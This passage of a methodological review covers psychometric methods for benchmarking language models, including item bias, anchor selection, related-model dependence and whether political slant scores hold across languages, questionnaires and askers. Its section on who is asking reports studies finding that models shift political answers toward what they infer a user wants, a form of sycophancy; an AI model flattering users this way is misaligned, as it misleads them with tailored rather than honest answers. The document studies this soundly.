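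A lack of strict flags is also weak evidence that the developers' models behave alike, because the samples are small. When 21 models are compared with 11, the standard error of the log odds ratio is about 0.75 even on an item that half the models pass. Such an item would need an odds ratio of about 17 to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 398 tests. The simulated cutoff works differently, but no cutoff could reliably detect modest differences in samples this small.

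The study also compared 48 closed models with 33 open ones. The closed models passed 78% of items and the open ones 51%, yet no item met the strict cutoff for flagging. This looks like impact, since the closed models refuse more in general and no single item stands out after accounting for that.

### Why narrower matching removes flags

Ackerman and Ma (2025), in *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective*, build on the idea behind SIBTEST that DIF comes from a second skill besides the one the test targets. They stress that DIF occurs only if the item depends on the second skill and groups equal in the target skill differ in the second. In their example, answers to maths story problems reflect reading as well as maths among fourth graders, some of whom read poorly, but mostly maths among fifth graders who can all read the problems.

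With two skills, the item curve becomes

log-odds of a right answer = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d

Here θ₁ is the target skill, θ₂ is the second skill, a₁ and a₂ are how much the item depends on each, and d is how easy the item is. Among respondents with the same θ₁, the gap between the groups is roughly a₂ times their average difference in θ₂. The gap is zero if the item doesn't use the second skill or if the groups have the same average θ₂.

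Suppose a test has 300 harmful requests and 100 copyright requests. (The numbers in this section's "suppose" examples are invented.) One developer's models refuse 90% of the harmful requests and 60% of the copyright ones, while another's refuse 80% and 90%. Both refuse 330 of the 400, so an analyst who matches models on the total treats them as equal. Every item then shows a gap, with the first developer's models refusing harmful requests 10 points more often and copyright requests 30 points less often. If the analyst instead matches models on their copyright score, the gap on the copyright items disappears.

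Something like this probably happened with HarmBench. Refusal of direct requests correlated at 0.79 with refusal of requests in scenarios, but at only 0.45 with refusal of copyright requests. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training, and much less on whether it classifies the request as harmful.

But the example also shows that a flag can disappear even when developers really differ. One developer's models refuse fewer copyright requests, and matching on the copyright score hides this, just as matching on a political total hides a slant that runs through every item. Stewart and colleagues make the same point about their own result, because the narrower scores came from the items under test and could have absorbed real differences between the developers.

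### Finding out what the second trait is

In a political test, the second trait could be slant, a legitimate skill or noise. The statistics are the same in each case, so someone has to read the item. Suppose one developer's models do unusually badly on a factual question about rent control whose true answer favors the political right. The models may tend to reject claims that favor the right. They may be weak on housing economics, which is a legitimate thing to test if the benchmark covers economic policy. Or the correct answer may be option C, and these models may tend to avoid C.

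Before discussing politics, reviewers should rule out explanations unrelated to a question's content, such as which answer is correct. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed the answers of 1,348 models to BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning tasks. In its navigation task, the 145 items whose answer is "No" and the 105 whose answer is "Yes" formed separate clusters that suited different models. A reviewer who read the questions without the answers could have missed this pattern and looked for a difference in content instead.

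Hindsight is another problem, because people can find a reason for almost any flag once they know which group it favours. Ackerman and Ma end by printing four items from a standardised test and inviting readers to guess which group the analysis favoured. Researchers could do the same with their reviewers, showing people from both political sides 12 flagged items without the results and asking them to predict the direction of each. Random guessing would get ten or more right only about 2% of the time, so a score that high would be good evidence that the reviewers understand what caused the flags.

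Writing new questions is a more direct check. Roussos and Stout (1996), in *A multidimensionality-based DIF analysis paradigm*, recommend forming hypotheses about the second trait and testing them on bundles of questions that share it. For the rent-control question, researchers could write several questions that need the same knowledge of housing but whose true answers suit the left. If the models lack the knowledge, they should do badly on these too. If they resist claims that suit the right, the gap should disappear or reverse. Moving the correct answer from C to A would test for a preference between options.

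### Flags that cancel, and anchors that need cleaning

When flagged items favour different groups, their effects can cancel in the total score. On a BBH task about humorous changes to names, two variants of Mistral 7B got 109 and 113 of 250 items right. But Luo and colleagues found that one variant did about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A, and the other about 35 points better when it was C.

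How much cancellation matters depends on the claim. Suppose ten items favour one developer's models by 15 points and ten others favour another's by 15. The total is fair to both, so it can support a ranking. But the balance doesn't help a user who asks only about the topics of the first ten items, and a shortened test that keeps more items of one kind loses it. Researchers should therefore report the direction of every flag as well as the net effect on the score. Stewart and colleagues' tables count flags but don't show which developer each one favours. Thirteen items are 3.3% of the test, so even if one developer's models had passed all of them and the other's none, the gap in average scores would have moved by only 3.3 percentage points.

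The direction of the flags also affects the matching score. In an earlier example, a 20-point gap on five of 20 items showed up as a 15-point gap on those five and a 5-point gap the other way on the remaining 15, because the matching score included the five faulty items. If five items had leaned one way and five the other, their effects on the total would have canceled out, and all ten would have shown their full gap.

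Anchor purification is meant to remove this distortion. The analyst repeatedly drops flagged items from the matching score and retests all the items until the list of flags stops changing. If the first round catches three of the five faulty items, two remain among 17 anchors, and the false gap on the sound items falls from 5 points to about 2.4. The gap falls to zero once all five are removed. *A scale purification procedure* removes only one or two items at a time, because the test results for different items depend on each other when many are faulty.

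Purification can go badly wrong when most of the items are faulty. Suppose the 20-point gap affects 12 of the 20 items. Matching on the total shrinks the gap to 8 points on those 12 and creates a false gap of 12 points in the other direction on the eight sound items. The analyst therefore drops the sound items first, and the 12 that remain look clean because they all share the same gap. Chen and colleagues warn about both kinds of error, which statisticians call masking (faulty items hide one another) and swamping (sound items look faulty). They add that the p-values from the final round are unreliable because the analyst has used the same answers to choose the anchors and to test the items.

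Kopf, Zeileis and Strobl (2015), in *A Framework for Anchor Methods and an Iterative Forward Approach*, wrote that choosing anchors was still a major challenge, and language models can make it harder. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* found DIF between English and Swahili in 69% of the MMLU items it tested, so a method that assumes most items are free of DIF would be hard to trust there. In a political test, purification is safest when used to remove faulty items from the matched non-political anchors.

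### Related models are not separate evidence

Many language models are related to one another, unlike most people who take an exam. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) started with 1,000 open models from a public leaderboard, but only 869 were distinct, and those came from 50 combinations of base family and size. This redundancy did little harm to the estimates of item difficulty, which had a correlation of 0.99 between two random halves of the models. Both halves contained members of the same families, though, so the correlation doesn't show that the items would be equally hard for an unrelated family. Redundancy does inflate the evidence for any result that researchers get by counting over models, including a difference between two groups of models.

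The HarmBench comparison has the same weakness. Anthropic's 11 models include Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 twice each, with and without extended reasoning. OpenAI's 21 models include three releases of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that such clustering may have inflated the number of flags. Their simulations treated the models as independent once ability was accounted for, so they couldn't reproduce quirks that related models share. Shared quirks may also explain some of the 50 items that passed the ordinary cutoff after narrower matching.

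Matching models on ability doesn't remove these family resemblances. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with similar estimated abilities could still differ in their average answers depending on their family. Models derived from Mistral made up most of one separate branch.

Running the same model again adds even less information. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked about 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. Errors on the same item typically had a correlation of about 0.9 between two answers from one model, and about 0.6 between answers from different models. If n answers have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

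n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.9, 30 answers from one model are worth about 1.1. The correlation of 0.6 between models is less of a problem for DIF than it looks, since some of it probably comes from features of the items that affect both groups equally. The damage comes from models in the same group being more alike than models in different groups.

Repeated answers still help to measure how one model behaves. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that they are draws from a single model's range of possible answers, so counting them as separate participants makes the results look more precise than they are. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers to plan sample size around the number of independent units, such as distinct prompt conditions, rather than the number of answers.

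### How many models would be enough

Item 2 in the earlier worked example had an odds ratio of 0.375 and a p-value of 0.18 with 80 models. With the same percentages and split between bands, the test would need about 150 models to reach p = 0.05. If the test had 100 items, the Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.0005, and it would need about 400 models.

Even studies of those sizes would miss a true odds ratio of 0.375 about half the time, because chance would often make the observed gap smaller than the true one. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 260 models for a single item, or about 600 with the correction.

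All these figures assume independent models. If the models instead come in families of four, each wholly within one group, and family members' answers have a correlation of 0.5 after accounting for ability, then four relatives provide as much information as 4/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6 independent models. The 150 models needed would become 375, and the 400 would become 1,000.

Item-response studies of safety benchmarks mostly have samples well below these numbers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* used 192 models, 36 of them from the developer of Qwen. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, used 29 to 82 models for each of six benchmarks. Neither study compared item curves between groups of models, which takes more data than fitting one set of curves to all of them.

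Even a single set of curves can be unstable with so few models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* fitted curves to half of its models, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination, and checked them in the other half. On HarmBench, those items kept only 38% of their estimated discrimination. If an item happens to separate a small set of models perfectly, its best-fitting curve is infinitely steep, so some items get very high discrimination estimates by chance. Adding priors that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised the figure to 76%, but priors also influence the results, most strongly for the items with the least data.

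The same study shows why the matching variable should be chosen with care. A single factor explained only 47% of the variation in the models' abilities across the eight benchmarks, while three factors explained 77%. The three reflected how strictly models refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness, so matching models on one overall safety score could easily create flags like those on HarmBench.

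Benchmarks on which nearly every model does well cause another problem. In the study by Spagliardi and colleagues, 67 of 77 models gave safe answers more than 95% of the time on one benchmark. The item curves still give these models a wide range of ability estimates, but a model near the top fails so few items that its estimate depends heavily on them.

### Getting more out of the models there are

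A hierarchical regression adds a term for each model family and estimates how much families ordinarily vary. A difference between groups then counts as evidence only if it is large compared with that variation. This method uses every model, but it needs several families in each group. If all of a developer's models belong to one family, no calculation can separate the family's effect from the developer's.

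A single term per family also captures only part of the resemblance between models, because it ignores the branches within each family. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes the same problem with human languages, which resemble each other because they descend from common ancestors. Linguists increasingly use full family trees instead. A tree of language models would be harder to draw, because developers don't always disclose what they built on, and a model trained on another model's output has, in effect, more than one parent.

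Clustering by lineage is simpler and stricter. The analyst treats each family as one unit, shuffles the group labels among whole families, and checks how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. With three families in each group, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10 and no result can be significant at the 0.05 level. With four families in each group, the smallest possible p-value is 0.03. Testing 100 items with a Bonferroni correction requires eight families in each group, which may be feasible when comparing American and Chinese models but not when comparing OpenAI and Anthropic.

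For a claim about two particular models, researchers can treat the questions, rather than the models, as the sample. Suppose each model answers 200 questions whose true answers suit the left and 200 whose true answers suit the right. One model gets 80% of both kinds right, while the other gets 80% of the first kind and 68% of the second. The 12-point contrast has a 95% margin of error of just under 12 points, so the test is just able to detect a difference between the two models. Questions on the same topic may be related, which would widen the margin. The result doesn't extend to the developers' other models, and it can't be used to identify individual faulty questions.

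Checkpoints (versions saved during training) and fine-tuned variants are an easy source of extra respondents. They are most useful for studying the items. If researchers fine-tune copies of one model to lean in different directions, the copies' answers show which items are sensitive to slant. The copies add little to a comparison of developers, and counting them as separate models will make p-values too small. Items that detect deliberately partisan training may also miss the subtler slant that ordinary training produces.

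When nobody knows in advance which groups to compare, a map of models and items can suggest some. The method Luo and colleagues used gives every model and every item a position in a two-dimensional space:

log-odds of a right answer = θ + β − distance

θ is the model's overall performance and β is how easy the item is. For a given θ and β, a model does better on items that are close to it. To test whether the clusters followed the answer key, the researchers looked at each item's ten nearest neighbours from the same task and counted how many had the same correct answer. They then shuffled the answers among the items 200 times to see what chance would produce. A political version could shuffle the labels "suits the left" and "suits the right" within each topic.

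The main drawback is that the method needs data from many models. Luo and colleagues used 1,348 models from a pool of 3,732 for their map. The map also doesn't explain the positions it shows, and the pattern can depend on how researchers score the answers. In a separate experiment with 18 models, items clustered by correct answer more strongly when the score came from option letters than when it came from the full text of the options. The choice of what to treat as noise can also change the results a great deal. Two models on the large map had totals only 14 items apart, but they moved hundreds of places in opposite directions in the ranking when Luo and colleagues removed the estimated effect of the correct answers from the scores.

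## Checking that a score means the same across languages, instruments and askers

The comparisons so far have mostly been between groups of models. A single model can also get different scores when the questions are in French, when they come from another questionnaire, or when the person asking mentions being a Republican. Either the model's slant differs between these conditions, or the test measures it differently. A test has measurement invariance when it relates to its latent trait in the same way in every group or condition. Where this holds, a change in the score reflects a change in the trait.

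### Three levels of invariance

The standard check treats each answer as a straight-line function of the trait:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

The intercept is the average answer when the trait is zero, and the loading is how much the answer changes when the trait rises by one point. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, describe three levels of invariance, each of which adds a requirement:

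| Level | What must be the same in every language | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items go together | No numbers yet |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How the trait relates to other things, such as model size |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average positions |

Suppose one model has a slant of −2 and another +1, and an English item has an intercept of 5 and a loading of 1. (The numbers in this section's "suppose" examples are invented.) The models' average answers are 3 and 6. If the Spanish version has an intercept of 6 and the same loading, the answers are 4 and 7. The gap between the models is still three points, but both look further right in Spanish than in English. If the French version has an intercept of 5 and a loading of 0.5, the answers are 4 and 5.5. The gap has halved, although neither model's slant has changed.

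To test for invariance, researchers first fit the equation separately in each group. They then force the loadings to be equal across groups, and after that the intercepts. If the fit gets noticeably worse at one of these steps, that level of invariance fails. A common rule allows a drop of about 0.01 in the comparative fit index, which has a maximum of 1. Invariance makes the groups' scores comparable, even if the scores differ.

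Weak ability and answering habits affect different parts of the equation. If models answer from content on only a share r of the French items, attenuation multiplies the French loadings by r. A habit of agreeing changes the intercepts instead. If answers are scored from left to right, the habit raises the intercepts of items where agreement is right-wing and lowers those of items where agreement is left-wing. An analyst who finds that pattern should suspect the habit before the translation.

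### Partial invariance, approximate invariance and vignettes

Full scalar invariance often fails, especially when researchers compare many countries. Suppose a group of models gives the same answers in English and French to three of four economic items, but answers the fourth two points further right in French. If the analyst assumes scalar invariance, the models' estimated position is half a point further right in French on average. Under partial invariance, the analyst gives the fourth item its own French intercept, and the estimated position does not change. Partial invariance is the better choice if the fourth item is badly translated. But if it is the only item about trade unions, and the models really do lean further right on unions in French, partial invariance removes a real difference from the estimate.

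*Facing off with Scylla and Charybdis* (Van De Schoot, Kluytmans and colleagues, 2013) compares scalar and partial invariance with a compromise called approximate invariance. The analyst assumes that differences between groups are close to zero instead of exactly zero, usually by giving them a narrow normal distribution. This suits a test with many tiny translation differences. But as *Approximate Measurement Invariance* explains, this assumption also pulls a group that differs a lot towards the average, which makes large differences harder to detect. The alignment method assumes nearly the opposite, that most items work identically and a few do not.

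Anchoring vignettes are extra questions used to correct for differences in how people use a rating scale. In 2004 the political scientist Gary King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico to rate how much say they had in their government, and then to rate invented people on the same scale. The Chinese respondents rated themselves higher than the Mexican respondents did, but they also rated the invented people higher. When the researchers compared each person's self-rating with their ratings of the invented people, the order of the two countries reversed.

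The same method could work for a model. Suppose it answers "agree" in English and "strongly agree" in Spanish to a statement that business taxes should rise. The researcher asks it in both languages how Ana, who wants a small increase, would answer. If its answer for Ana also changes from "agree" to "strongly agree", it is probably using the Spanish scale differently. If its answer for Ana stays at "agree", its own position seems to have changed. A vignette about a firm opponent of the increase would also test comprehension, since a model that gives the same answer for Ana and the opponent has not understood the Spanish.

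Vignettes work only if all respondents understand the invented people in the same way and each respondent uses the scale the same way for those people as for themselves. A chatbot could easily fail the second condition, because developers train many chatbots to be cautious about their own political views but not about an invented person's.

### Five models in three languages

In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave the Political Compass test to five models in English, Spanish and French, four times in each language. Lower scores are further left on the economic axis and more libertarian on the social axis.

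| Model | Economic: English | Economic: Spanish | Economic: French | Social: English | Social: Spanish | Social: French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 | −3.87 | −3.23 | +0.31 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 | −5.28 | −6.74 | −7.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 | −6.09 | −6.67 | −6.92 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.28 | −6.28 | −5.96 | −6.03 | −6.44 | −6.65 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −6.59 | −6.18 | −5.35 | −6.55 | −7.39 |

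Every model scores left of centre in every language, but the models' ranking changes with the language. Of the ten possible pairs among the five models, four or five change order between English and either of the other languages, depending on the axis. Some of these reversals mean little because the scores are so close. GPT-4o and Mistral Large, for example, are only 0.06 points apart on the English social axis. Other reversals are larger. Mistral Large has the least left-wing economic score of the five in English and the most left-wing in Spanish, which accounts for all four Spanish reversals on that axis.

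If a language changed the intercepts and loadings equally for every model, it would shift all the scores together and stretch or shrink the gaps, but the models would stay in the same order. Except among near-ties, such reversals must therefore come from language affecting models differently, so no single correction for "Spanish" would fix the ranking.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues also checked whether the official translations caused the shifts between languages. They used the translation program DeepL to make new Spanish and French versions from the English, and 55 of the 62 Spanish statements came out differently. Of the 13 language shifts that had not depended heavily on which items were in the test, 12 remained. Paraphrasing the statements in all three languages had a larger effect. GPT-3.5's economic shift of 2.1 points between English and Spanish disappeared, while the other four models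 all showed clear leftward shifts, which only one of them had shown before. On another political questionnaire, from the website IDRlabs, scores still differed between languages, but often for different models.

### Could weak French explain GPT-3.5's score?

GPT-3.5's economic score differs by almost five points between English and French, and both of its French scores are near the centre. If the model understood French poorly, attenuation could pull its scores toward the centre in this way. Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested neither comprehension nor answering habits, so any explanation is an inference from their published scores.

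If random answers score zero, attenuation alone could explain the difference between the languages only if GPT-3.5 answered about 15% (0.87/5.65) as many items from content in French as in English. That is hard to believe, because across the 62 items its answers to the official French version and to a paraphrase correlated at 0.79, compared with 0.81 for the two English versions. A model that was mostly guessing would not answer different wordings so similarly.

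A habit of agreeing in French fits the scores better. Agreeing counts as left-wing on half the economic statements and right-wing on the other half, so the habit would pull the economic score towards zero. On the social axis, agreeing mostly counts as authoritarian, so the score would rise and could pass zero. GPT-3.5's scores moved in both of these ways. Weak French might still be part of the cause, if the model agrees when it is unsure what a statement means. Comparing the share of "agree" answers in each language would quickly show whether the model agrees more in French.

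Weak French cannot explain the shifts in the other four models' scores. It would bring the scores closer to the centre, but all four models moved further from the centre on the social axis, and three did on the economic axis.

### Studies that find less difference

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They put the 239 voting-advice statements that Ceron and colleagues had collected to 15 models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They compared languages only for the six models that passed at least half of their tests of consistency across wordings. These models' overall left–right positions did not differ significantly between English and the other languages. A few differences appeared on single issues, such as more support for environmental protection in German, Spanish and Italian.

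One of the six models, a version of GPT-3.5, showed significant differences between languages on particular issues, but nothing like a collapse to the centre in French. This is further evidence against the idea that GPT-3.5 could not read French political statements. The answer format may matter more, because Weeber and colleagues reduced every answer to agreement or disagreement, whereas the Political Compass also counts how strongly a model agrees. A model that agrees more strongly in one language would get a different score on the Political Compass but the same result in their data.

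Their statistics could also have missed modest differences. The main regression allowed each model its own language effects and used Mixtral 8x7B as the reference model, so the main language coefficients describe Mixtral, not an average of the six models. The tests for individual models treated answers in different languages as unrelated samples, although the statements were the same. For example, a model's agreement with 20 statements might range evenly from 0% to 90% in English and be five points higher on every statement in French. All 20 would move in the same direction by chance only about once in 500,000 times, but a test that ignores the pairing would miss the difference because the two sets of scores overlap so much.

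The training experiment is more persuasive. Training two of the models to lean left or right, using only English party manifestos, shifted their opinions by almost the same amount in all five languages. Much of what produces the political answers therefore seems to be shared across languages, even if each language adds some distortion of its own.

More recent models vary widely in how consistently they answer across languages. In Barmettler's test of 48 Swiss referendums, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98% of the votes, Claude Opus 4.6 on 94%, Llama 4 Maverick on 58% and Mistral Large on 50%. Mistral's share of Yes answers rose from 17% in German to 82% in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers, though it refused 42% of the Romansh questions. Limited ability in Romansh is an obvious possible explanation. Limited ability is a less convincing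 explanation for Llama, which answered Yes 65% of the time in German and 94% in Italian, a widely used language. A near-constant Yes looks more like an answering habit.

### Ability tests shift in translation too

Translation can change how an item works even when the item has no political content. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* found differential item functioning (DIF) relative to English in about half of the translated maths items it tested and a third of the general-knowledge ones. The study used about 100 models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. For each language, it used the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking was most stable across languages as anchors, then tested whether each remaining item was harder or easier than the anchors predicted.

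The average change in difficulty was 1.14 on the log-odds scale for the maths items and 1.50 for the knowledge items. Multiplied by 2.35, these become 2.7 and 3.5 on the Educational Testing Service's scale, where 1.5 counts as large. The averages ignore whether an item became harder or easier, so chance errors inflate them. Even so, the changes are far bigger than the differences in difficulty that human exams usually show between boys and girls.

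Difficulty was more stable across languages for science and medicine than for business, the humanities and social science. Political items are more like the less stable subjects. Researchers who use a comprehension test to match models also need to check that test for differential item functioning (DIF). A score of 30 out of 40 in French may not indicate the same ability as 30 out of 40 in English, and matching on it could create or hide a difference in slant.

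Language effects on slant also seem to be concentrated in particular items. In the study by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, five statements accounted for 57% of the total economic movement between English and Spanish, ignoring the direction of each change. Bilingual readers can check five statements in an afternoon. Before looking at any answers, the researchers checked all 62 statements for changes of meaning and flagged ten. Leaving those out did not reverse any of the clear shifts between the two languages, so obvious translation errors were not the main cause.

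### Questionnaires and referendums

Changing the instrument can alter the conclusion more than changing the language. Barmettler first gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss voting-advice website, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. Most models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing ones. Barmettler then had nine leading models vote on the 48 referendums after reading a short official summary of each. One refused nearly every question, and the other eight mostly agreed best with Die Mitte and the FDP, parties of the centre and centre-right.

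Barmettler's preferred explanation is that Smartvote's questions are mainly about principles, while a referendum proposes a specific law with its costs. Left-wing parties recommended change more often than other parties did, so a model that tends to vote against change will look less left-wing on referendums. For Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large, the two models that voted No on most proposals of either kind, the move to the centre may be another case of unbalanced keying. The other six voted Yes about half the time, so a general tendency to vote No can't explain their results.

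Memory of the results might explain the move towards the centre. The referendums took place between 2021 and 2026, and the models had probably read about many of the results. GPT-5.4's votes matched the actual outcome 97.9% of the time. Barmettler argues that remembering outcomes could not explain the move, because an outcome does not determine which party a vote agrees with. But centre parties tend to be on the winning side in Swiss referendums, so a model that repeated the results would agree with those parties more often than with parties at either end. It would also give the same answer in every language, as GPT-5.4 nearly always did. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy on votes held after a model's release, but there were few such votes, only eight each for Llama 4 Maverick and Cohere's Command A.

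The comparison of individual models is only weak evidence that the two instruments disagree. A model's position on Smartvote did not predict its direction on the referendums (correlation −0.25), but with eight models the data are compatible with correlations from about −0.8 to +0.55, which includes fairly good agreement. The models also had very similar positions on Smartvote, and a narrow spread makes any correlation harder to detect. The change in the group's average position is better supported, because the gradient from left to right parties shifted in the same direction for all eight models.

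Researchers can use a questionnaire to learn how a model talks about political principles, but they should test it on bills to learn how it would advise a voter on one. A general claim about "the model's politics" would need results from both to agree, preferably with bills too recent to be in the model's training data.

### Three hundred ways of asking

Even with one questionnaire, researchers have to choose the instructions, the answer labels, the order of the options and much else. Debevc and colleagues varied eight such features of the Political Compass at once, including the language (14 options), the introduction and the wording of the instructions. With an assigned political role, there were 134,400 possible combinations. They tested 300 combinations for each model, role and level of numerical precision, choosing them so that every option appeared about equally often.

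Changing the language typically moved the coordinates by 0.5 to 0.8 points, much less than the French shift in GPT-3.5. When the models played political roles, the roles mostly kept their relative positions in all 14 languages. Slovenian and Persian did not consistently cause larger shifts than French or German, although they would be expected to if the amount of training text in a language were the main cause. The wording of the instructions and the labels on the answers also had noticeable effects.

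Suppose language, instructions and answer labels independently move a score with standard deviations of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 points. Their combined effect has a standard deviation of √(0.36 + 0.25 + 0.16), or about 0.9 points. If two research teams each test a different model and choose all three independently, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points from these choices alone. A one-point gap between models in different papers is therefore very weak evidence that the models differ. Using the same set-up for both models removes only the error that affects both equally.

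Debevc and colleagues found that scores became more sensitive to small changes in the prompt at a low temperature, where a model almost always gives its most likely answer. Ten identical answers to one prompt can therefore make a score look more precise than it is, and running ten different prompts would be a better use of the same budget.

### Who the model thinks is asking

A questionnaire prompt normally doesn't say who is asking, but the model may infer it. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested six models on 500 American survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed most. With no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. When the prompt included the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question,"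 that share fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, to 14–43%.

No fixed correction could remove the effect of who is asking, because the models reacted so differently. Their scores were within seven points of one another when the asker was anonymous and up to 29 points apart when the asker was a Republican.

An asker who claimed to be a progressive Democrat raised the share to only 85–93%. On the researchers' measure of distance between answers, the shift for the conservative asker was eight times as large. Much of that asymmetry probably comes from the ceiling, since a model that already gives the Democratic answer three quarters of the time has little room to move left. In log-odds, which allow for this ceiling, the conservative asker's shift is about twice as large. Using the middle of each range as a rough guide, the progressive asker moves the share from 73.5% to 89%, or 1.07 in log-odds,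 and the conservative asker moves it from 73.5% to 28.5%, or 1.94.

Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models' usual left lean comes partly from fitting answers to what the asker seems to want. When they asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the answers described a researcher, pollster or academic. In a separate test on the 30 most divisive questions, the models predicted 75% of the time that an anonymous asker wanted the answer Democrats prefer. They predicted this 87% of the time for a stated progressive and 19% of the time for a stated conservative.

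Their own control conditions count against a large effect of this kind. If models lean left because they tailor their answers to an imagined academic, the answers should move right when the asker is clearly someone else. On the same 30 questions, the answers moved right by only 0.035 on the distance measure when the asker was an "ordinary American". They moved by 0.032 for a retiree, almost not at all for a student, and by 0.47 for the conservative Republican. Most of the lean therefore remains when an apparently ordinary person asks, though the models may predict that ordinary people want left-wing answers too.

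The prompt is also ambiguous, because "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" could be read as a request for a conservative answer. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that the models that leaned furthest left moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80), and that models following an instruction would show the opposite pattern. But if every model obeyed the instruction and ended up in roughly the same place, those that started further left would have moved further. The correlation fits both explanations, and with six models it isn't quite statistically significant.

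*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used a clearer design. Thirteen models commented on short, balanced news items, and the prompt described the user's political type as background information. A panel of three language models, two of them also among the 13 tested, scored each comment from −10 (left) to +10 (right). All 13 models shifted towards the politics they associated with the user, by up to 9 points to the right and 7 to the left. These shifts are much closer to symmetrical than the eightfold difference, as expected when models do not start near a ceiling.

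Models that reacted more to a user's identity tended to react less to the user's stated opinion (correlation −0.76). Llama 3.3 70B was among the least responsive to identity but the most responsive to opinions, while Kimi K2.5 moved away from the opinions users expressed. A test that varies only identity or only opinion would miss the effect of the other.

A weak model may give every asker the same answer because it can't predict what conservatives, for example, tend to think about an issue, and so can't shift towards what a conservative wants to hear. Researchers can check this by asking the model how a conservative Republican would answer each question. If it can predict those answers and still doesn't change its own for a conservative asker, the stability is much better evidence of a fixed position.

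### Does invariance have to be strict?

Survey researchers disagree about how much a failed invariance test matters. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-invariance?* that the problem is overstated and that much of it is an arithmetic result of answer scales having ends. When a country's average is near one end, its answers have little room to vary, so the items appear less closely related there even if people understand them in the same way.

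This happens because the slope of the item curve changes with P, the probability of a given answer. The slope is aP(1 − P), where a is the discrimination, so it is 0.25a at P = 0.5 and about 0.05a at P = 0.95. A straight line fitted to respondents near the top would have about a fifth of the loading of a line fitted to respondents in the middle, although both groups follow the same curve. This is a danger with language models because they often give nearly unanimous answers. Fitting curves instead of straight lines removes much of the problem but requires more models.

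Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that several of these arguments are wrong. One dispute is about whether a trait causes the answers or the answers define the trait. Intelligence is usually taken to cause right answers, so items that measure it should correlate. A cost-of-living index is defined by the prices in it, so the prices of bread and rent can move separately. Welzel and colleagues treat cultural values more like the index. Their critics answer that they haven't justified this choice or dealt with its drawbacks for checking whether a questionnaire is valid. In *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel and colleagues stand by their claim and offer a mathematical proof that differences between group averages on closed scales create non-invariance.

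A slant score can reasonably be an index that summarises what users receive on 60 chosen topics. The topics in such an index don't have to correlate, but the score doesn't measure slant on topics outside the list, and the choice of topics must be justified separately. People who claim that a model "is left-wing" usually assume an underlying tendency that should also show up elsewhere, so they need evidence of invariance.

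The end of a scale compresses scores without changing their order, so this compression cannot explain why Mistral Large was the least left-wing of five models in English but the most left-wing in Spanish.

Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023) show in *Does strict invariance matter?* that scalar invariance is enough to compare groups' average positions on the trait when items have several ordered answer options and the statistical model is correct, but not when items have only two options. Yes-or-no answers contain too little information to distinguish a weaker link to the trait from noisier answering. Tests like the Swiss referendums therefore need more caution than four-option questionnaires, particularly when a model answers less consistently in one language.

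Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023), in *Why full, partial, or approximate measurement invariance are not a prerequisite*, go further and argue that meaningful comparisons are possible without invariance. When items disagree about the size of a difference, researchers have to choose what they mean by the difference, because they can't work that out from the data. In the earlier example with four economic items, the models were half a point further right in French when all four items were counted, and no further right when the fourth was left out. Both figures are correct, the first for the whole questionnaire and the second for the other three items. Researchers can publish both and print the fourth item so that readers can judge it.

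Five or six models rarely provide enough data for a formal test, and it is more useful to check whether a particular conclusion holds when the language, wording or asker changes. Passing this check does not prove that the score measures slant. Gemma 3 1B, for example, answered the Political Compass at the level of chance, so it would get about the same score in every language and with every asker.

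## Scoring free text for slant

Developers, newspapers and academics now often test a chatbot for slant by giving it the kinds of requests people ordinarily make, such as explaining a policy, drafting a letter or arguing a case, and scoring what it writes. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) moves away from multiple-choice tests like the Political Compass because they cover only a small part of everyday use and miss slant in framing or emphasis.

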